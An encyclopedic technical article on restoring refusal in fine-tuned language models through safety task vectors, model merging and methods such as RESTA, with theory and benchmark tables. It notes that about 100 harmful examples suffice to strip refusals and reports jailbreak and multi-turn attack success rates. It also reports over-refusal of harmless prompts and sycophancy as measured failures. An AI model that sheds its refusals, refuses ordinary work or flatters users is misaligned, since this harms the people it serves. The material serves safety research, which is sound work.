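# Safety task vectors and safety-preserving model merging

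## Weight differences, merging and the loss of refusal

A safety task vector is the weights of a safer version of a language model minus the weights of a less safe version. Adding this vector to the weights of a third version may restore its tendency to refuse harmful requests without further training. Safety-preserving model merging applies the same idea to combining several models into one, with the aim that the merged model still refuses such requests.

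A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed calculation that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts the weights, and a saved copy of them is called a checkpoint. The longest stage of training uses a huge amount of text and produces a base model, which continues text but does not consistently help or refuse. Further training on instructions, preferred answers and refusals produces an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Many users then fine-tune the aligned model by training it a little more on a small set of examples for their own purposes.

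Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead freezes the original weights and learns, for each chosen weight matrix $W$, a correction $BA$, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width (the rank) of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The user can add the finished correction to $W$, so a LoRA fine-tune is also a change in the weights.

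### How harmless training weakens refusal

Neither kind of fine-tuning reliably preserves refusal, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the first well-known evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. The share of harmful instructions that received an answer with the worst harmfulness grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, and for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) found that safety fell under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and applied weight arithmetic to the problem.

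The effect persists in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models on five harmless datasets. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses a request for instructions on robbing a bank. After 200 LoRA steps on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it begins a numbered plan, but after equally long training on GSM8K instead, a set of school mathematics problems, it still refuses.

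The effect on refusal depended a lot on the training data. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points, while mathematics and medical exam questions mostly changed it by a few points. Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did. On the same three instruction datasets, Llama-3.1-8B answered 54–84% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning and 34–59% after LoRA, up from 0.7% before fine-tuning.

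Mathematics data are not reliably safe. GSM8K raised the figure for OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that kept its refusals in the experiment of Cao and colleagues. Differences in the training recipe or the test prompts could explain the disagreement. Chance could also explain part of it, since repeating a run with another random seed shifted the result by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

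A simple linear readout of the internal activations, fitted on the aligned model and then frozen, still separated harmful from harmless requests in all 138 fine-tunes, even though refusal had weakened. This makes it more plausible that a small correction to the weights could restore refusal than if the model had to relearn the distinction.

### Task vectors

Let $\theta_0$ stand for the weights of some checkpoint and $\theta_t$ for the weights after fine-tuning on task $t$. The task vector is the difference

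$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0,$$

and task arithmetic builds a new model from one or more such differences:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t .$$

Each $\alpha_t$ is a scaling coefficient. A positive coefficient adds the effect of the training (addition), a negative one subtracts it (negation), and a sum over several tasks is meant to give one model several skills (combination). A toy model with three weights shows all the operations.

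| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| After training on French | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| French task vector | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| After training on code | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Code task vector | 0 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Addition: checkpoint plus half the French vector | 0.55 | −0.20 | 0.95 |
| Negation: checkpoint minus the French vector | 0.40 | −0.20 | 1.10 |
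| Combination: checkpoint plus both vectors | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the third weight is back at its original value because French training lowered it and code training raised it by the same amount, so the merged model loses both changes. Real models have billions of weights and many such conflicts. Merging methods such as TIES and DARE try to reduce these conflicts by removing some of the differences before adding the rest.

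Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced this arithmetic in 2022, and much of the safety work builds on their experiment with toxic text. To make the language model GPT-2 Large less toxic, they fine-tuned it on toxic comments, took the task vector, and subtracted it from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. They also found that vectors from three tasks could improve performance on a fourth, related task without any training data for it.

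Subtraction worked less well in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), where plain negation on Llama-2-7B could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper's explanation is that the toxic vector shares components with the vectors of unrelated tasks, so subtracting it also removes useful things. Removing the shared components from the vector first, with the help of seven other fine-tuned models, made the subtraction work. The difficulty is general because a task vector contains everything that changed between two checkpoints, including changes unrelated to the behaviour it is named after. This also applies to safety vectors, which are usually aligned weights minus less safe weights.

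### Why adding weight differences can work

It is not obvious that any of this should work. A network's output depends on its weights in a highly non-linear way, and a point halfway between two good settings could easily be a bad one. The usual answer starts from geometry. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, survey the evidence that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay in the same basin of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. One can then move in a straight line from one model to the other,

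$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

without passing through weights that perform much worse than both ends. Linear averaging is the simplest use of this: it takes the midpoint, or a weighted mean, of the models. For the two toy fine-tunes the midpoint is 0.55, −0.05, 1.00, which is the starting checkpoint plus half of each task vector. SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc instead of the straight line, turning one set of weights gradually into the direction of the other. This avoids the shrinkage of a plain average, since the midpoint between two arrows of equal length that point in different directions is shorter than either.

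If $L$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, the loss of the averaged model exceeds the mean loss of its two parents, with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, by at most $\tfrac{L}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$. Halving the distance between the parents cuts this bound to a quarter, and short fine-tunes of the same checkpoint lie close together. However, the bound covers only what the loss measures. Harmful requests are a tiny part of ordinary text, so a merged model could lose many of its refusals with little change in its average loss.

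Averaging the weights of models trained separately from random starting points usually fails outright. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change its behaviour, so two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. Averaging their weights then mixes unrelated units. Fine-tunes of a common checkpoint avoid this problem because they inherit the same ordering.

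Safe passage between two models is still not enough for task arithmetic, which also needs each vector to leave the other tasks alone. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave this requirement a name, weight disentanglement, and an exact form. Suppose task $t$ has its own set of inputs $D_t$, and that these sets do not overlap. With $f(x;\theta)$ for the model's output on input $x$, disentanglement means

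$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=\begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_i\tau_i) & \text{if } x\in D_i,\\ f(x;\,\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no } D_t.\end{cases}$$

The combined model responds to a French input as if only the French vector had been added, and to an input from neither task as the original checkpoint would.

They tested how closely this holds in CLIP, a family of models that link images with text, by counting how often adding a second task vector changed the prediction on the first task's images. Predictions rarely changed near the pretrained weights, but interference grew once both scaling coefficients went above 1. Networks with random weights lacked the property, so pretraining seems to produce it. Where the property held, the arithmetic was useful but imperfect. Adding eight task vectors to the smallest CLIP model they tested raised its average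 accuracy on the eight tasks from 48.4% to 71.4%, roughly three quarters of the accuracy that separate fine-tunes achieved.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested an older hypothesis that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves as a linear function of them, in which case adding vectors would automatically add their effects. When they put the same task vectors into a linear approximation of the network, average accuracy on the eight tasks dropped to 57.1%, so the non-linear part of the network contributed to performance. Linearity did help keep the tasks separate, however, and when they fine-tuned a linearised network from the start, the combined model reached 76.5%.

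In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove that, under a linear approximation, a pretrained model keeps tasks separate if they rely on different internal features. To first order, adding a second task's vector $\tau_j$ changes the output on an input $x$ by $\tau_j^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, which is the overlap between the weights the vector changes and the weights the output on $x$ is sensitive to. This overlap is zero when the tasks use separate features, but generally not when they share features. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation rarely occurs in practice.

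The theory's definition assumes that tasks have separate inputs, and its proof assumes that they use separate features. Neither assumption is reliable for refusal. Classifying cars and reading handwritten digits involve different images, but harmful requests share their subjects with harmless ones. A question about making a poison gas and a question about treating exposure to it draw on much the same chemistry, so fine-tuning on chemistry will affect the features behind both. Whether a safety vector affects other skills therefore needs to be measured in each case.

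### Measuring safety, over-refusal and usefulness

The standard safety measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines it, for a set $H$ of harmful prompts, as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge labels the answer to } x \text{ unsafe}\big].$$

The "attack" need not involve any trick, and a plainly worded harmful request counts. Most of the trouble lies in the word "judge".

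The simplest judge searches each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts every answer without them as a success for the attacker. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 answers. The list was right 77.5% of the time and missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the model had declined in indirect language. A language model trained to recognise refusals was right 90% of the time. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching did better, agreeing with people on 90.0% of answers, against 96.3% for WildGuard, a trained classifier. Results from a phrase list depend on how a model words its refusals, which is a drawback in this field because its methods alter the model and may change that wording.

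Judge models also make mistakes. A check of 500 labels in *SARSteer* (2025) found 43 safe answers that the judge had marked unsafe and three unsafe answers that it had marked safe. All 43 opened with a clear refusal and went on to harmless remarks on the same topic. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that common safety judges performed close to chance on 6,642 human-labelled answers from adversarial tests. Another automatic judge had already flagged these answers as harmful, so the sample leaves out the easy refusals and the result is not the error rate on ordinary tests.

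Such errors would matter less if they fell equally on every model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what happens when they do not. If $\alpha$ is now the true share of unsafe answers, the expected measurement is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Take two systems that both answer unsafely half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. With rates of 76% and 16% on the first system, the measured ASR is 0.46. With 90% and 30% on the second, it is 0.60. A repair method that merely changed the style of a model's answers could produce a gap of that size.

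The prompts and the number of attempts also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues found supposedly harmful test prompts that break no sensible rule, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so a study that counts the best of many samples cannot be compared with one that takes a single answer.

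A model can get a low ASR by refusing everything, so a safety test needs to be paired with a test of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a set of safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. When asked how to kill a Python process, a routine programming question, Llama-2 replied with a refusal to help harm a living being. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and unsafe answers in 21 models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in a test called OR-Bench but still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. It refused only 1.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, so a single over-refusal test can also be misleading. Over-refusal is easier to score than unsafe answers, as two judge models agreed closely on it across the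 21 models (r = 0.99) but much less on unsafe answers (r = 0.36). The near-zero correlation between the two failures was measured across different models, so it does not show that one can strengthen refusal within a single model without raising over-refusal.

Usefulness, or utility, usually means accuracy on the task for which someone fine-tuned the model, such as the share of GSM8K problems it solves. This measure can miss damage elsewhere, since a repaired model may stay as good at mathematics but get worse at writing or translation. Some experiments therefore add a control task that the edit should leave unaffected. In the negation tests on CLIP, for example, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues allowed only edits that kept at least 95% of the original accuracy on a general image benchmark. Most methods also have a setting, often the scaling coefficient, that trades safety against task performance,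 so a single pair of safety and task scores cannot show which of two methods is better. It is fairer to compare their safety–utility frontiers, which show the best task performance each method attains at every level of safety as its settings vary.

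## How a safety vector is extracted

Since a safety vector contains every difference between two models, its content depends on the choice of both. One can write it as a sum,

$$\delta = s + h + y + \varepsilon,$$

where $s$ is the change that makes a model refuse harmful requests, $h$ is general helpfulness and instruction-following, $y$ is style in a broad sense (tone, format, language, subject matter), and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation between training runs. Nobody can read these four parts directly off the weights, and they may overlap. The sum is still useful for comparing the recipes, because each recipe tries to cancel different parts of it.

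| Recipe | Formula | What it needs | What remains besides safety and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned minus base | $\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}$ | Two published checkpoints | Helpfulness and style |
| Aligned minus a compliant copy | $\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{harm}}$ | An aligned model and a few harmful examples | Style of those examples, side effects of the training |
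| Contrastive weight steering | $\theta_{+}-\theta_{-}$ | Two fine-tunes on opposite examples | Anything else that differs between the good and bad answers |
| Constitutional adapter | $\Delta W_C-\Delta W_K$ | Two small adapters and two synthetic corpora | Differences in subject between the corpora |

### Aligned weights minus base weights

Many developers publish both the base and aligned versions of a model, so computing this vector takes one subtraction. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) used it in *Chat Vector* to give chat abilities to models in other languages. They trained Llama-2-13B further on Traditional Chinese text, fine-tuned it on Chinese instructions, and then added the difference between Llama-2-Chat and Llama-2. The share of unsafe answers fell from 37.5% to 2.5% on prompts about crime and from 66.0% to 7.5% on prompts involving insults.

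The vector improved much more than safety. The model's score for following ordinary instructions rose from 6.13 to 7.37 out of 10. In a sample conversation, it also used information from an earlier message, although its Chinese fine-tuning data contained only single exchanges. Huang and colleagues wanted a complete chat model, so these gains were useful to them, but the gains also mean that $h$ is a large part of the difference.

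Some of the extra content caused an unwanted switch to English. With the full vector added, another model, Chinese-LLaMA-13B, gave only 20.9% of its answers to the safety prompts in Chinese, and most of the rest were in English. Halving the vector brought Chinese back to 99.9% of answers but raised unsafe answers to the insult prompts from 2.5% to 47.5%. A single scaling coefficient multiplies every part of the vector, so lowering it to reduce the English also weakened the refusals.

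Inspecting the weights does little to separate the parts. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of several models, tensor by tensor (a tensor is one block of weights, such as a matrix). Only 2 of 339 tensors were identical in Qwen2.5-7B, and none of 291 in Llama-3.1-8B. The average size of the change, relative to the weights, ranged from 0.6% in Mistral-v0.3 to 11–16% in the Llama-3.2 models, so adding the full difference is a much bigger edit in some families than in others. The repair method Safe LoRA uses the same subtraction, but to find the directions in which alignment moved the weights.

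### Aligned weights minus a compliant copy

Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided the base model because its difference from the aligned model mixes safety with helpfulness. They started from the aligned model and fine-tuned a copy on harmful questions with compliant answers, $D_h$, until it stopped refusing:

$$\delta = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{harm}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{harm}} = \text{FineTune}(\theta_{\text{aligned}}, D_h).$$

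The copy keeps most of the original's helpfulness, so most of $h$ should cancel. The method is practical because removing refusal takes far less data than training a model to refuse; 100 examples were enough here. Adding half of the resulting vector to LoRA fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-Chat cut the average share of unsafe answers from 18.6% to 5.1%.

However, the vector depends heavily on those few examples. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew the questions from CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions that they also used to test the repaired models, so they had to check the method on three other test sets. The training could also teach the copy to give longer answers or to open with a cheerful agreement, and after the subtraction the safety vector would include the reverse of those habits.

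Damage to general ability may enter the vector in the same way. *LSSF* (2026) describes the weight change from harmful fine-tuning as a loss of safety plus a "general suppression component" that impairs ordinary tasks. *EnchTable* (2025) constrains the harmful training to get a purer vector. *SafeGene* (2026) trains a small adapter to imitate an aligned teacher and adds a penalty for losing general ability.

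The recipe also assumes that the changes that make a model less safe are the reverse of those that would make it safer. Training the same model in both directions can test this.

### Contrastive weight steering

Contrastive weight steering fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another copy towards its opposite, and takes the difference:

$$\delta = \theta_{+}-\theta_{-} = (\theta_{+}-\theta_0)-(\theta_{-}-\theta_0).$$

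The starting weights $\theta_0$ cancel out, along with any change that both fine-tunes make. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) applied this method to pairs of answers that people had ranked for harmlessness. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. To train the opposite model, they swapped the labels, so both models saw exactly the same questions and answers. They made a second vector for helpfulness in the same way.

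The two fine-tunes changed the model in only partly opposite directions, which is evidence against the assumption that losing safety is the exact reverse of gaining it. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated vectors and −1 for exact opposites. Between the changes towards and away from harmlessness, it was −0.61 in Llama-3.2-3B, −0.68 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.47 in Mistral-7B. If the two changes are equally long, they share $(1+\cos)/2$ of their squared length, which is 16% to 27% for the three models. Subtracting one change from the other removes this shared part.

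Using both directions worked better than using the positive one alone. In Llama-3.2-3B, the harmlessness score from a separate scoring model rose from −2.27 to 1.97 with only the positive changes added, and to 3.59 with the full differences added. Part of this gain may come from a larger step, because the positive and negative changes have a cosine of −0.61, which makes their difference about 1.8 times as long as either change alone. A fair test would first scale both vectors to the same length.

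Subtraction can also leave mostly noise. When Liang and colleagues repeated the DPO training on Llama-3.1-8B with other random seeds, the harmlessness vectors were almost identical (cosine 0.999). They then tried PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that trains a model to score well with a reward model. The individual fine-tunes still agreed fairly well across seeds, with cosines of about 0.88 to 0.90, but the vectors obtained by subtracting them had a cosine of only 0.21. The PPO runs probably shared mostly general drift, which the subtraction removed. With the PPO vector, the model scored higher on harmlessness than with the DPO vector (5.93 against 3.25), but it refused 69.8% of a set of harmless factual questions, against 10.1% with DPO.

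The contrastive idea comes from activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activations as it runs, without changing the weights. A common way to find the direction is to subtract the average activation on one kind of prompt from the average on another. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that such a shift is like a rank-one LoRA update restricted to a single direction, so weight changes can express more. This extra flexibility doesn't guarantee a better result from limited data. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), activation steering beat LoRA at every training-set size on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. However, the LoRA in that test was an ordinary fine-tune, with no opposite fine-tune subtracted from it.

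### Constitutional adapters

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, first tried contrasting refused harmful requests with successful jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The result generalised poorly to jailbreaks outside the training data, so they removed all harmful requests from training.

Their replacement began with the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long statement of how the models should behave and why. Claude Opus 5 used it to write roughly 18,000 documents, mostly stories about AI characters and some conversations in which an assistant advises people on difficult choices. A nearly identical process produced a control corpus of the same size from an invented handbook on careful work, with material on gardening, travel and home repair but no ethics.

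They trained one LoRA on each corpus from the same starting values and subtracted the control:

$$\Delta W = B_C A_C - B_K A_K, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha\,\Delta W.$$

Here $C$ stands for the constitution and $K$ for the control. The model should learn the habits of Claude's synthetic prose in both runs, but the values only in the constitution run. A toy example with three weights shows the intended effect of the subtraction.

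| Change in the weights | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety content | +0.30 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Style shared by both corpora | +0.10 | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| Chance, constitution run | +0.02 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Chance, control run | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| **Constitution run** (safety + style + chance) | +0.42 | +0.39 | −0.10 |
| **Control run** (style + chance) | +0.09 | +0.42 | −0.19 |
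| **Constitution minus control** | +0.33 | −0.03 | +0.09 |

The constitution run alone changes the second weight a lot, although safety doesn't depend on it, and moves the third in the wrong direction. After the subtraction, all three weights are close to the safety content, and their cosine similarity with it rises from 0.63 to 0.99. The subtraction doesn't cancel chance variation, because that differs between the two runs.

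The combined adapter in the main experiment had about 426,000 parameters. Lowet and Kurzeja trained it on the base version of Qwen3.5-4B, then added it to the instruction-tuned version without further training. LoRAs trained directly on the instruction-tuned version defended better against attacks spread over several messages but had no consistent advantage elsewhere.

The next table compares the adapter with its two components and with refusal steering, a form of activation steering that adds the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The LoRA figures are averages over three seeds.

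| Qwen3.5-4B | Unmodified | Control LoRA | Constitution LoRA | Difference LoRA | Refusal steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, four fixed jailbreaks | 35% | 48% | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| ASR, PAIR (an attacker model rewrites its prompt) | 44% | 99% | 19% | 3% | 4% |
| ASR, two multi-turn attacks | 97% | 94% | 83% | 67% | 90% |
| Leaks information in a simulated office | 39% | 41% | 2% | 3% | 8% |
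| Encourages a user's delusions (1–10, lower is better) | 8.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Refuses safe XSTest prompts | 5% | 9% | 22% | 24% | 15% |
| Solves BigCodeBench programming tasks | 46% | 39% | 21% | 25% | 44% |

Subtracting the control helped most against attackers that adapt to the model's replies. It made little difference on the fixed jailbreaks or on leaking, where the constitution LoRA was already effective. The difference LoRA still failed against two thirds of the multi-turn attacks.

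Activation steering reduced sycophancy more than the difference LoRA did. It reduced the encouragement of delusions more, and the score for deferring to users against better judgement fell from 7.0 to 2.5 with refusal steering and to 3.6 with the LoRA. The LoRA did better against multi-turn attacks and on leaking.

The difference LoRA improved safety but nearly halved the share of programming tasks solved, while refusal steering hardly changed it. Over-refusal ranged from 12% to 40% of the safe XSTest prompts across seeds, and the seed with the most refusals had the best multi-turn defence. Some of the apparent variation in quality may therefore be differences in how cautious the models are.

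Lowet and Kurzeja addressed this by varying the strength of each method. The difference LoRA gave better multi-turn defence than refusal steering at every level of over-refusal they compared. That comparison excluded programming, where the LoRA's loss was largest. In three other model families, the effects were generally smaller and less consistent.

### Testing whether a vector is specific to safety

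A vector specific to safety would change how a model handles harmful requests and leave most other behaviour alone. A good test also needs a comparison vector of similar size, made the same way from data without safety content. Fine-tuning on harmless data can change refusal behaviour by itself, so comparing a repaired model only with an unrepaired one can't show that the safety content caused the improvement.

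The aligned-minus-base vector clearly isn't specific to safety, since it also affects instruction-following and language. Bhardwaj and colleagues showed that their vector from the compliant copy preserved most task performance, which is encouraging. They did not compare it with a vector from an equally short fine-tune on harmless questions, so some of its effect may have come from the format or length of the answers.

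The preference vectors come from a closely matched comparison, since the two fine-tunes differ only in which answer counts as better. Human rankings can still reflect several qualities at once. When Liang and colleagues added the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors to Llama-3.2-3B, the model's score for psychologically supportive answers rose from −4.57 to −1.92, although neither vector was trained on counselling data. This overlap may be desirable, but it makes the vectors less specific.

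Lowet and Kurzeja went furthest by testing the control separately. They also built versions of the adapters that act on activations, and in this form the control alone cut leaking from 39% to about 15%, even though its training data had no ethical content. It also cut correct tool calls from 78% to 45%. Because the test counted a leak only if the model carried it out through a tool call, some of the apparent improvement could be a loss of skill. The control LoRA reduced tool use by less and did not reduce leaking, so a loss of skill doesn't explain the LoRA version's gains.

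A control can also distort the result if it has its own effect on safety. Lowet and Kurzeja's control made several attacks more successful, so subtracting it might just have added refusal back. They checked this by applying the control in reverse, which also weakened the defences. In the activation version of the control, its directions were nearly unrelated to the refusal direction (cosine about 0). Both results are evidence against that explanation. Neither the control nor its reverse improved the defences overall, which suggests that the benefit comes from an interaction between the two adapters.

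The two training runs still did not match exactly. The constitution runs used all 16 planned passes over the data, while the control runs stopped early. The control corpus left out interpersonal conflict as well as ethics, so the difference may contain some of that subject matter.

Even a closely matched control can change a model's behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studied training data that make a model misbehave broadly, and paired nearly every harmful dataset with a control that shared its prompts, domain and format. Most controls had little effect, with an average shift in behaviour of at most 0.090, but training Ministral-3-14B on the secure-code control produced a shift of 0.275. Subtracting such a control would add the reverse of its side effects to the safety vector.

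## Adding a safety vector and subtracting a harm vector

In February 2024, Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic), the simplest repair that uses a safety vector. They compute the vector using their compliant copy. Adding it to the fine-tuned model takes one addition per weight.

### A model of damage and repair

RESTA rests on a simple model of what fine-tuning does. Training an aligned model on a new task produces a useful change $u$, but also moves the weights backwards along the safety vector $\delta$ by some amount $\lambda$:

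$$\theta_{\text{tuned}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + u - \lambda\delta .$$

The repair adds $\gamma$ times the same vector:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\delta = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + u - (\lambda-\gamma)\delta .$$

If $\gamma$ is smaller than $\lambda$, part of the damage remains. If the two are equal, the model keeps the useful change and regains all of its original safety. If $\gamma$ is larger, the repair pushes the weights further along the safety vector than they were before fine-tuning. The model may then refuse more than the original did, or lose other abilities, because the vector affects more than safety.

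Setting $\gamma = 0.5$ would leave 0.3 of the vector missing from a model with $\lambda = 0.8$ and add 0.3 too much to a model with $\lambda = 0.2$. The weights alone don't determine $\lambda$, because they give only the total change $u-\lambda\delta$, and every value of $\lambda$ is consistent with that total for some $u$. In practice, people have to choose $\gamma$ by testing the repaired model.

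The model also assumes that all the damage lies along one known vector. More generally, the damage could be $-\lambda\delta + r$, where $r$ is perpendicular to $\delta$, and no choice of $\gamma$ removes $r$. If the damage had a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $-\delta$, the best $\gamma$ would still leave a remainder 80% as long as the original damage. This remainder might matter a lot or very little, since a large change in the weights can have a small effect on refusal.

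### RESTA at a fixed coefficient

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five datasets: Chinese, Hindi and English versions of Alpaca, a set of programming exercises, and the GSM8K mathematics problems. They did this once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning.

They chose the 100 CatQA questions for the safety vector from those that the English fine-tuned model had answered unsafely. They made one vector for LoRA and another for full fine-tuning, and kept both fixed across all datasets and tests, with $\gamma = 0.5$. GPT-4 judged the answers. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on CatQA, which was 2.18% for the original model.

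| Fine-tuning data | LoRA | LoRA, repaired | Full | Full, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 36.03% | 14.98% | 28.87% | 7.09% |
| Hindi | 21.16% | 6.20% | 8.04% | 1.27% |
| English | 33.21% | 13.54% | 33.98% | 9.38% |
| Code | 46.39% | 20.93% | 26.98% | 3.85% |
| Mathematics | 31.07% | 10.46% | 12.91% | 1.82% |
| **Average** | **33.57%** | **13.22%** | **22.16%** | **4.68%** |

RESTA reversed about 65% of the average increase in harmfulness after LoRA and 87% after full fine-tuning, with only a small loss in task scores. The two settings used different vectors, and half of one may change the weights much more than half of the other, so these results don't show that 0.5 was closer to the right coefficient for full fine-tuning.

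After full fine-tuning on Hindi or mathematics, the repaired models were slightly safer than the original. The model predicts this when $\gamma$ exceeds $\lambda$, but the differences are about five answers out of 550 for Hindi and about two for mathematics. The LoRA model trained on code still gave unsafe answers to a fifth of the questions.

Since the vector came from CatQA questions, testing it on other kinds of harm is fairer. HarmfulQA covers 98 subtopics, which Bhardwaj and colleagues describe as separate from the CatQA categories. On HarmfulQA, RESTA cut the average share of unsafe answers from 18.21% to 5.85% after LoRA, and from 10.6% to 1.54% after full fine-tuning, compared with 1.53% for the original model. The vector's effect clearly extended beyond the questions used to create it.

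The paper also tests DARE, here dropping a random 30% of the fine-tuning change and scaling up the rest before adding the safety vector. On CatQA this lowered the averages slightly further, to 12.17% for LoRA and 4.34% for full fine-tuning. On HarmfulQA it made the fully fine-tuned models slightly worse, at 2.16%. The paper's headline figure of 5.1% after LoRA includes DARE and averages the three test sets other than CatQA. Adding the safety vector without DARE gives an average of 6.2% on those sets.

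### Tests by other groups

*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu et al., 2024) built the safety vector from 1,000 harmful questions and answers in a different dataset, BeaverTails. RESTA then reduced the unsafe share on CatQA from 21.2% to 0.7% after full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, and from 35.5% to 0.3% after fine-tuning on code. Overlap between the vector's training questions and the test questions therefore can't explain the good results on this model.

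Wu and colleagues object to adding the safety vector to every weight, because this can disturb weights important for the new task. Their alternative, IRR, identifies weights that are important for refusal and that fine-tuning changed in the opposite direction to the safety vector. It resets those weights to their original values and adjusts others to compensate. On CatQA, it did about as well as RESTA.

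Results on other models are less consistent. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) applied RESTA to four chat models after LoRA training on GSM8K and measured unsafe answers to two sets of harmful requests, DirectHarm and HEx-PHI.

| Model | DirectHarm: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% | 4.3% |
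| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 11.9% | 7.9% | 14.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 18.8% | 11.5% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 18.3% | 13.2% | 17.3% | 16.2% |

RESTA reversed most of the damage to Qwen-2 on DirectHarm. The repaired model still did badly on that test, but the original was almost as unsafe. On HEx-PHI, RESTA reversed only 1.0 of the 5.3 points that the same model had lost. If all the damage lay along the safety vector, a single step would probably reverse a similar share of it on both tests. The difference suggests that some of the damage lay in other directions, although HEx-PHI has only 330 questions, so one point is about three answers.

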